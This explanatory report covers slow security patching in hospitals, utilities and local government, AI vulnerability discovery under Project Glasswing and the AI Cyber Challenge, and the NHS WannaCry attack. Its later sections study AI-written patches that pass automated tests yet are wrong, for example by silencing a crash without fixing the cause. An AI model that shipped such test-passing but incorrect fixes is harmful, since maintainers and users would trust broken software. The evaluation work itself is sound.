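# Why hospitals, utilities and local governments are slow to apply security fixes, and what AI can change

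## How a fix travels from the programmer to a running machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its settings, that an attacker can use to steal data, alter a system or stop it working. A fix, or patch, is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Software makers publish fixes all the time, and the organisations that run the software must install them on every affected machine. Hospitals, electricity and water utilities, and local governments often take weeks or months to do this, and some of their machines never receive the fix.

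Attackers take advantage of the delay. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a US telecommunications company, examined more than 22,000 data breaches. Excluding breaches caused by staff error or misuse, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, which made this the most common way in. AI systems now find vulnerabilities and write fixes far faster than people used to. Whether that protects a hospital or a waterworks any sooner depends on which steps take up the time between the first report of a flaw and the installation of the fix on the last machine.

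### The stages of a fix

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library, which is freely available code that many products reuse. A manufacturer has built this library into the monitoring stations where a hospital's nurses watch patients' heart rhythms. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainer, the person or group that manages the code. The maintainer confirms the flaw, fixes it, checks that the fix breaks nothing else and publishes a new numbered version, called a release. Around this time, the flaw usually receives a CVE number, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

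Engineers call this the upstream fix because it is made in the original code, and the products that use that code are downstream. The monitoring stations are still vulnerable. Their manufacturer has to notice the new release, work out which of its products contain the old one, add the corrected code to its own software and build a new version. Engineers then test whether the station still raises the right alarms, and for some products a regulator or certifying body must also approve the changed configuration. After that the manufacturer can issue an update.

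The hospital's IT staff try the update on a spare station, if they have one, to see whether it still exchanges data with the records system. They agree with the ward on a maintenance window, a planned period when the stations may stop. Someone installs the update on each station and restarts it. Someone should then check that every station runs the new version. Busy teams easily skip this check, but without it they can miss an installation that failed without an error message, or a station that was in a cupboard that day and still has the old software.

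| Stage | Who controls it | What a hospital or utility can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone who examines the software, including attackers | Look for flaws, if it has specialists |
| Report | The finder | Report what it finds |
| Code change | The maintainer | Propose a change to open-source code; it cannot accept one |
| Upstream release | The maintainer | Nothing |
| Product build | The product's maker | Nothing, unless it builds the software itself |
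| Validation | The maker, sometimes with a regulator or certifier | Nothing |
| Customer testing | The institution | All of it, given a test system |
| Maintenance window | The managers of the ward, plant or office | All of it |
| Installation | The institution, or the supplier where the contract says so | Often all of it on office computers, less on specialised equipment |
| Verification | The institution | Most of it; for sealed equipment it relies on the supplier |

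Sometimes a hospital has to wait for only one outside organization instead of two or three. On an ordinary Windows server, for example, Microsoft writes, builds, tests and publishes the fixes for its own code.

### When the exposure window opens and closes

The exposure window is the time from when attackers can use a vulnerability until a given machine is protected against it. Each machine has its own window, so two identical stations on the same ward can be exposed for different lengths of time. The window closes when the machine is running the corrected software, or earlier if the hospital applies an effective compensating control, such as isolating the machine on the network so that the attack cannot reach it.

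The start of the exposure is harder to date because attackers do not announce what they know, so analysts use a date they can observe: the day the flaw became public, the first recorded attack, or the day a scanner first found the flaw on the machine. Qualys, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, counts from first exploitation and calls the result the "Average Window of Exposure". It argues that counting from public disclosure can miss part of the danger. In its analysis, half of the 52 exploited vulnerabilities were under attack before disclosure.

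Which stages fall inside the window therefore depends on whether attackers or the researcher found the flaw first. If attackers did, every stage counts, and a maintainer who writes the fix in a day instead of a month shortens the exposure by about a month, provided the later stages also finish that much earlier. If the researcher found it first and kept it private, the report and the code change happen before the window opens. Publishing the upstream fix may then open it, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Some maintainers warn manufacturers in advance for this reason. If they do not, the window includes the manufacturer's whole build and validation, then the hospital's testing, its wait for scheduled maintenance and the installation.

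### No fix, no release, or no installation

A machine can stay vulnerable for different reasons. Sometimes no fix exists, because nobody has reported the flaw, the maintainer has not got to it, or the maker has stopped supporting the product and left its owners with a legacy system. Writing fixes faster helps most directly in these cases, though for an abandoned product somebody must still have the source code and the right to publish a new version.

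In other cases, the maintainer has fixed the library but the product's manufacturer hasn't released an update that customers can install. The hospital can press the manufacturer for one or shield the machine from attack. Hospital staff can seldom copy the fixed library onto the machine themselves, because the manufacturer may have locked the system and an unapproved change may put the warranty or certification at risk.

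Sometimes the maker has released a fix but the institution has not installed it. The institution then causes most of the delay, unless its contract allows only the supplier to install fixes.

Statistics on remediation (everything done to remove a vulnerability from an institution's machines) rarely show why a fix was delayed. A scanner records that a machine was vulnerable last week and still is today, but not whether the administrator was waiting for a manufacturer or for a time when the machine could be taken offline.

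### How long remediation takes

Verizon's figures on this point cover more than 13,000 organisations across all sectors, but only vulnerabilities in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have already used. The *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) from Edgescan, a security-testing company, counts only 1,484 entries in the catalogue at the end of 2025, a year in which 48,185 new CVEs appeared. CISA also adds a flaw only when there is a clear action to take against it, usually installing an update from the maker. Organisations therefore have the most reason to fix these vulnerabilities, and makers have released updates for most of them.

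In 2025 organisations fully remediated 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities on their systems, down from 38% in 2024. Full remediation means patching every affected machine, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had patched none of the affected machines for 16% of the vulnerabilities, up from 12%, and only some of them for the remaining 58%. The median organisation also had more KEV vulnerabilities to fix, 16 compared with 11 in 2024.

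A year-end count treats a flaw found in December as a failure, even though there was little time to fix it. Verizon therefore also used more than a billion records from Qualys to track individual instances, each being one vulnerability on one machine. After 28 days, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The share still open then levels off at about 9%, or 47 million instances that nobody seems likely to fix soon.

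Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) reports slower patching, with organisations taking 175 days to resolve half of the KEV vulnerabilities that the company detected and 621 days to resolve half of all the others. Bitsight observes organisations from outside, whereas Verizon drew on scanners inside organisations that had chosen to run them. Organisations that pay for a scanner probably patch faster than average, so the 43-day median may well understate how long the typical small utility or county office takes.

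### What a median leaves out

The median time to fix also leaves out machines that are never fixed, which matters a good deal for institutions with old equipment. Suppose staff fix six of ten vulnerable machines, after 3, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40 days, and never fix the other four. The median over the completed fixes is 9 days, but half of the ten machines aren't protected until day 20. If staff had never fixed the machine that took 40 days, the median over completed fixes would improve to 8 days, even though one more machine would be open to attack.

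Tenable's *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability*, an older study by another maker of scanning software, found that the median time to remediate all instances of a vulnerability was 40 days. That median covers only the cases organisations had finished, so it leaves out the 32% of vulnerabilities that remained unremediated after a year.

The same thing happened in the records behind Verizon's curve. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Qualys's account of the data it supplied, reports that the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days in 2025. That median did not reflect the rise in the share still open after four weeks, which went from 27% to 35% that year. Verizon's own median of 43 days covers only the vulnerabilities that organisations finished with, about a quarter of the total, so it doesn't show how long the rest will take.

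A survival curve avoids the problem. It shows the share of instances still open after each week, so unfixed machines stay in the count. For hospitals and utilities, the flat end of the curve often matters most, because a machine that cannot take an update will remain there for years, even if the median time to fix is short.

### How much an institution can take in

Absorption capacity is the rate at which an institution can receive, test and install fixes without harming its service. Nobody has measured exactly this rate. The closest measure is the share of open vulnerabilities that organisations close each month, which the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analyses security companies' data, has estimated several times.

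*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* (Cyentia Institute, 2019) counted the vulnerabilities open in each of about 300 organisations and the number each closed per month. It averaged both counts over time and fitted a line through the results on logarithmic scales. The typical organisation closed about one in ten of its open vulnerabilities each month, whatever its size. A Cyentia Institute commentary on the study suggests this is because larger organisations have more staff but also more complicated systems to look after, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

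Later studies found similar rates. The eighth volume in the series covered around 500 organisations and found that they fixed roughly 15% of their vulnerabilities a month, again regardless of size, according to the trade publication GRC Outlook. Vumetric's *Only 10% of vulnerabilities are remediated each month* (2022) reports a rate of about 10% from a 2022 study that used outside scans of some 1.6 million organisations, supplied to Cyentia by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard. Bitsight's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month* measures something different, the share of affected enterprises that deal with a particular flaw each month, and puts it at 5%.

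If an institution closes a constant share *c* of its open vulnerabilities each month and *N* new ones arrive, the backlog settles at *N*/*c*, the level at which monthly closures equal arrivals. That is ten months' worth of arrivals if *c* is 10%, and a little under seven if *c* is 15%. If arrivals double and *c* stays the same, the backlog eventually doubles too. At 10% a month, about half of any batch is still open after six months.

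These rates show what organisations did, which may be less than they could have done. Many vulnerabilities pose little danger, and a sensible team leaves them unpatched. The estimates also do not measure harm to the service, so they cannot show how much faster a hospital might apply updates before they started to interrupt care.

Verizon's records suggest that organisations fix more vulnerabilities when the load rises, but not enough to keep up. Instances of KEV vulnerabilities grew by 78% between 2024 and 2025, to 527 million, while the number of organisations hardly changed. The shares still open at day 28 imply that organisations closed about 343 million instances within four weeks in 2025, nearly 60% more than the some 216 million closed the year before. They can increase their output this way partly because one automated rollout can close thousands of instances at once. *Security Stagflation*,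 from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes the same squeeze as a rising volume of findings combined with stagnant productivity in fixing them.

Verizon suggests there may be a limit to how fast organisations can fix vulnerabilities, a "speed of light" for remediation. In every year it examined, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after seven days, whatever the volume or the maturity of the organisation. Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools will not close the gap and that organisations need automated remediation, a product Qualys sells. However, the records show only when machines received fixes, not why the others took longer. Cyentia's 2019 results are also hard to reconcile with a universal limit, since the best performers closed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as the average firm and moved three times as fast.

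Speeding up the process requires finding the binding constraint, the step where saving time would shorten the whole process most. If a hospital stops its monitoring stations for updates only on the first Sunday of each month, an update that arrives two weeks before that Sunday is installed no sooner than one that arrives a week before. The constraint in this case is the monthly maintenance window. Elsewhere it may be a supplier that has not yet built the update, in which case even a weekly window would not help.

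### Whether these sectors are slower than others

It is only partly true that health care, utilities and local government lag behind other sectors, and the evidence is best for health care. In 2026, the security company Check Point compared critical exposures among its customers in four sectors and found that health care was slowest to close them, with a median of 158.8 hours (about 6.6 days). Only 7.7% of health care's exposures were closed within an hour, compared with 14.3% in government, 23.1% in finance and 30.0% in utilities. However, most of the health care exposures were leaks of internal information, many of which can be fixed by changing a setting rather than applying a patch.

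Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a customer's systems. Its *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* (2025) also found health care among the slowest of 13 industries to resolve the flaws these tests revealed, though relatively good at avoiding serious flaws in the first place. In Bitsight's data, however, health care took about the average time to fix KEV vulnerabilities, and technology companies were the quickest, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*.

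Governments differ in how quickly they apply fixes. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* reports that local governments and educational institutions were the slowest of all in the Bitsight data. But in Synack's *The 2026 State of Vulnerabilities Report* (2026), another set of results from security testing, public bodies cut their average time to fix critical vulnerabilities from 86 days to 52 during 2025. Technology firms slowed from 74 days to 98, and finance firms took 36. Synack's public-sector category includes both cities and large federal agencies, and the company credits the improvement to compliance mandates. A county without such a mandate may have improved much less.

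Utilities are even harder to rank. They were quickest in Check Point's one-hour measure. But in Tenable's (2025) study of a single flaw in Cisco equipment that spies had exploited, energy and utilities were among the three groups with the longest average remediation times, along with education and transport. Edgescan's 14 industries range from about 55 days for software to 123 for construction, with medical, government and utility customers in between. None of these comparisons is much help in judging the computers that control pumps and circuit breakers, which ordinary scanning often leaves out.

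Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of health care breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 38% in manufacturing. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries, so these figures are not conclusive.

How quickly an organization applies fixes may depend more on who made the software than on the organization's sector. In Cyentia's 2019 study, health care institutions took five times as long as the leading industries to close vulnerabilities. Firms in general took fifteen times as long to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Oracle, HP and IBM products as in Microsoft products.

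## What AI has sped up: Project Glasswing and the AI Cyber Challenge

AI has mainly shortened the first stages of the process, finding a flaw and writing the code that removes it. The largest public record of this change comes from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, build or maintain widely used software, and they used the model to search that software for flaws before attackers could get a similarly capable model. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

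After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. The public figures leave out what partners find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, so outsiders can check the findings only for the open-source projects.

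### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes its figures for open-source software on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before anyone has checked them. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real.

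Maintainers had received only 1,862 of these reviewed findings. Some of the other 4,000 or so are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report. It calls human review the "rate limiting step".

Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. It warns that these may include false positives. Altogether, maintainers of 680 projects received 5,087 reports. They responded to 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knows, released fixes for 629.

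These are upstream fixes, and Anthropic notes that a patch on its list may not be widely installed. One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each device also needs the new version. The published findings also include flaws in open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and in DHIS2, a health information system.

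Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserved the dashboard's text from 22 May. That text and Anthropic's progress report from the same day allow a comparison over just over five months.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
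| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and patches by about 23.

### Why the patch rate is hard to interpret

Many of the reports are recent, so it doesn't follow that maintainers can handle only one in eight. By convention, a finder keeps a flaw private for 90 days to give the maintainer time to fix it, and in May nearly all of Anthropic's reports were still within that period.

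Lack of time explains only part of the gap between reports and patches, however. By 2 November, maintainers had had the 1,596 May reports for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, which Anthropic removed from its totals in the autumn, but there would have to be a great many to account for the difference.

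Anthropic also misses some fixes, so the true number of patches is probably higher than 629. Maintainers often correct a flaw without publishing a security advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the change by scanning the code with Claude.

Other reports may never need a patch. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 63% of the reports sent by November, and even a confirmed finding may duplicate a bug the maintainer already knows about or concern code that an attacker can't reach. Maintainers also seem to deal with serious flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported to them, or 14%, more than twice the rate for all reports. Anthropic says these bugs take two weeks to patch on average. Like the medians in the previous section, that average may leave out bugs that are still unpatched.

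Anthropic attributes the low number partly to timing and counting, but it also says its reports are adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. False reports also take up maintainers' time, because someone has to investigate each one before rejecting it.

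Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), to help maintainers sort through reports. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that fixing the latest flaws is only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

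### The dispute over the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries reported in the May update but noted that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched, and thought there was "something fishy" about the data. He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which left readers to take the company's word. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

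Anthropic withholds details because describing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers, but it publishes a ledger containing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to see whether Anthropic has changed the finding. Until then, nobody else can judge whether the flaw was serious, so Schneier's complaint still applies to most of the total.

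In November, the security company VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 findings in the ledger were marked as fixed. By its count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes since September. Poireault (2026) repeated the figure of 217 in a trade press article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

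The dashboard shows faster patching than the ledger. VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that the dashboard listed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard count had risen by 208 to 629, while the ledger had gained 15, so the ledger is evidently a poor guide to the pace of fixing. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger reveals a finding's project and identifier only when its disclosure period ends. This may account for some of the difference, but the document does not reconcile the two counts. KIberblick also concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds and part rests on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support.

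VulnCheck has better evidence for its criticism of the reports' quality. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe, according to Garrity. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is likely to happen more often as findings wait in the queue. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

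VulnCheck also asks how 94.2% of reviewed findings can be true positives when the ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Part of the answer is that Anthropic's definition of a true positive includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The percentage measures how often the outside firms agreed that a bug existed, not how often a report gave a maintainer something useful to do. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

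### Companies that fix their own code

Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source projects patch theirs. In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and proposes fixes. Anthropic reported that in the first three weeks customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to the companies changing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure.

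The two figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic did not say how many companies used the tool, how many flaws it found or how serious they were, so there is no patch rate to compare with the 12.4%. A company can also choose to fix the easy flaws first.

Still, the explanation is plausible. A company that owns the code can decide to fix a flaw the same day. It pays programmers who know the code to maintain it, and it can test the fix on its own systems. An outsider who finds a flaw has to persuade a stranger to fix it, and that person may have a full-time job elsewhere.

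The Firefox example suggests that having staff and the authority to release fixes matters more than whether the code is open. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it and decides what goes into each release. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

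Hospitals and utilities seldom have that authority over the software they run, so they still have to wait for the supplier to release a fix, however quickly AI writes it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Glasswing's public figures mostly measure the discovery of flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether AI could also write the fixes in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest it ran with the health research agency ARPA-H. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had to work for about 143 hours without human help, and each could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on the use of AI models.

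*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, many modelled on historical ones, in real open-source programs such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. A system received either a whole program or a recent change to one. It could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by making the program crash, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It could also score by judging whether a bug report was genuine and by matching reports, inputs and patches that concerned the same flaw. Later submissions earned fewer points, and a high share of wrong answers reduced a team's total.

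Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The figures in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that the teams found and the organisers had not planted, and 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

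DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task here means one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of matched items, so this is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in all on computing and AI models. The $152 average also excludes the two years spent building the systems and the time a maintainer would need to review a patch.

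The results provide little direct evidence about medical software, because the organisers planted no flaws in the three Java projects they included that handle health data or medical images. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems kept running. Compiling Wireshark for the contest took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the collapse of two leading systems partway through.

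### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching tools on the same 63 flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, running the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. It came from Team Atlanta, which won the contest and included several of the researchers. The researchers gave both tools a crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, so the tools did not have to find the flaws.

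The researchers first checked each patch automatically. The program had to compile, the input that had triggered the flaw had to stop triggering it, and the project's own tests had to pass. Claude Code produced patches that met all three conditions for 53 flaws, and MultiRetrieval did so for 57. Two experts then reviewed these patches by hand. They found 20 of Claude Code's 53 wrong, or 38%, and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57, or 46%. That left Claude Code with correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval with correct patches for 31.

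One of the wrong patches was for Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives such as ZIP files. An archive can contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location. An attacker can use such a link to make the program write files outside the intended folder. A correct fix checks where each link leads and rejects only those that lead outside that folder.

The AI-written patch instead changed relative links, which give a location starting from the current folder, into absolute ones, which give the full path from the top of the disk. The attack no longer worked and the tests passed. But a relative link inside a folder still works after someone moves the whole folder to another computer, and an absolute one usually doesn't. The patch would have damaged ordinary users' files, and no test in the project checked for that.

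The AI models cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval across all the runs, but checking each tool's patches by hand took a person-week. At these error rates, reviewing the patches costs far more than generating them.

The best contest systems made fewer mistakes. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 21% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits, were wrong. All 11 patches from a third team, Shellphish, were correct, possibly because its system filtered patches strictly before submission. Two other teams had most of their patches rejected, largely because their systems sent bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Before submitting a patch, the more accurate systems generally tested it against several inputs that triggered the bug, fed the patched program random data or had an AI model criticise the patch.

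### Correctness in 2026

Newer models write better patches. In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of programming agent and model, and its members read all 630 resulting patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination fixed about 45 flaws correctly, or 71%, up from 52% for Claude Code in the earlier study. Even so, about 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination.

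The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of mistake. The most common mistake, found in 55 patches, was stopping the attack but changing what the program normally did. Another 38 patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and 28 added a safety check that was too weak.

In September, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test of 213 tasks in which the faulty code was outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent could not simply patch the spot where the program failed. The researchers also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, because agents may have seen the original fixes in training. On an older set of tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches were close copies of the human ones.

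The three best agents stopped the reported crash in more than 97% of tasks, but correctly fixed the flaw in only 57% to 59%. To count as correct, a patch also had to withstand other inputs that triggered the same flaw, pass the project's tests and leave the program's output unchanged on harmless inputs. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

Shen and colleagues explain the difference with a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. In mruby, a component called the compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a second component carries out. When one part of a program calls another, it passes along values called arguments. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments one by one, but it must pack 15 or more into a single list. The second component counts the arguments, and if there are 15, it treats what it received as a list.

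In one kind of assignment, two extra values are passed along with the arguments the programmer wrote, so the compiler has to start packing at 13 written arguments. One line of its code used 14 instead. With exactly 13 written arguments, the compiler left all 15 values unpacked, and the second component treated an ordinary value as the location of a list and read memory it should not have touched. mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler.

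The AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, which was all the older set of tasks required. But the compiler still passed the arguments wrongly, and other routines that read arguments had no such check, so a similar assignment could still trigger the flaw. When the first argument happened to be a list, it passed the new check, and the program treated its contents as the full set of arguments and produced a wrong answer without an error message.

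In a laboratory system or a plant controller, a silent error of this kind could do more harm than a crash, because staff would have no reason to distrust the result. This is one reason a manufacturer cannot safely skip its own testing, even when a fix arrives quickly.

Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) combined several AI agents in *PatchIsland* and reported repairing 84 of 92 vulnerabilities in their internal evaluation. This result can't be compared directly with the 57% to 59% in the harder test, because success rates depend heavily on the choice of flaws and on how strictly the researchers define a repair. Still, combining agents seems to help. When Team Atlanta had an AI model choose among patches from different agents, the chosen patches nearly always did better than the best single agent's on the difficult cases, and three candidates were enough to get most of the benefit.

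Spending more on a single agent helped much less. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the best agent's success rate rose from 59.2% to 61.5%. They could identify the failures only because they had a correct version of each program to compare with. A maintainer with a newly discovered flaw has no such version, and must work out what the program should do before deciding whether to accept the patch.

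## Hospital computers: WannaCry and a four-year record of late patches

Most of a hospital's computers are ordinary Windows machines, which get their fixes directly from Microsoft. Yet in May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted a third of England's hospital organisations through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

### The attack of 12 May 2017

Microsoft published the fix on 14 March 2017, according to William Smart's *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018). Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care in England, reviewed the attack for the government. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, emailed trusts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the fix. Smart dates these alerts to 16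 March and 25 April.

The attack began on Friday 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It used a flaw in how Windows shares files between computers, so it could spread across a network without anyone opening an email. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular internet domain, and it stopped if the domain responded. A security researcher activated this "kill-switch" on Friday evening, and WannaCry stopped locking computers.

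Organisations known as trusts run England's public hospitals, ambulance services and mental health services. WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts. It infected 34, locking staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection but still lost services, for example because they had shut down email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals.

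NHS England, which led the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer, though trusts reported no cases of harm. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, a later study of hospital activity data, found that admissions at the infected hospitals fell by 6%. These hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments and lost activity worth £5.9 million.

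Most of the devices WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which the fix was available. More than 90% of NHS devices used Windows 7, and only about 5% used Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft no longer routinely patched. People often blame the attack on XP instead, and *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a 2026 article, still does.

Trusts that still had Windows XP machines had no fix to install on them until Microsoft issued one immediately after the attack. An earlier fix would have helped these machines, but one was already available for most of the others.

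### Why trusts had not installed the fix

NHS Digital could ask trusts to install the fix but could not order them to. Before 12 May, neither it nor the Department of Health had a formal way to check which trusts had complied. NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May, so trusts also had many other warnings to deal with.

More than half of the local organisations that reported to Smart said they had not patched systems when required because they were worried about downtime in clinical services. A Windows patch usually requires a restart, during which staff cannot use the machine to look up a patient's records or test results. An update can also stop a clinical program from working, as the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed on a much larger scale.

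Smart had previously run IT at the Royal Free, a London hospital with more than 10,000 PCs and other devices. He told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that staff there continually weighed the technical risk of leaving a flaw open against the clinical risk that an update would disrupt a system in use. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said in its *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018) that trusts had often failed to act on warnings because they expected patches to affect other IT and medical equipment.

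Trusts gave these explanations after the event, and concern for patients is easier to admit to than an oversight. NHS Digital concluded in its own review that trusts with mature security had mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones had taken no action to improve. It also found that trusts in general had overestimated their readiness and had not identified cyber-security as a risk to patients. Both explanations can be true, because managers who see an hour of downtime as a danger to patients, but not the attack that the patch would prevent, will keep postponing the patch.

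Fear of downtime also cannot fully explain why trusts failed to protect themselves, because they could have done so without restarting clinical systems. The National Audit Office found that properly managing internet-facing firewalls would have kept WannaCry out, whether or not a trust had patched its computers.

Infected trusts tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 employing more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, some of them unsupported. But a large Windows network also gave WannaCry more machines to spread to, so the pattern may have little to do with slow patching. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and official ratings of a trust's leadership.

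### What changed afterwards

Patching sped up once the attack began. On 12 May NHS England asked trusts that had escaped infection to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. IT staff rebuilt and patched 95% of the infected general practices by 17 May and the rest by 19 May, even though many practices had no arrangements for remote patching and would have needed a visit. A few weeks later an attack called NotPetya used the same vulnerabilities and wiped out the entire IT systems of some multinational companies, but Smart told MPs that it did not affect the NHS.

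So the health service could install this patch within days when managers put it ahead of other work. We can't infer from this how fast it could patch routinely, because many staff had worked through the weekend to deal with a single flaw.

One permanent change required trusts to confirm within 48 hours of a high-severity alert that they had a plan to act on it, though they did not have to install the patch in that time. Smart recommended that every board have an executive director responsible for data security. He also recommended that an executive director, working with the medical director, have the authority to order regular maintenance of critical systems. One person could then settle the argument between the IT department and the wards.

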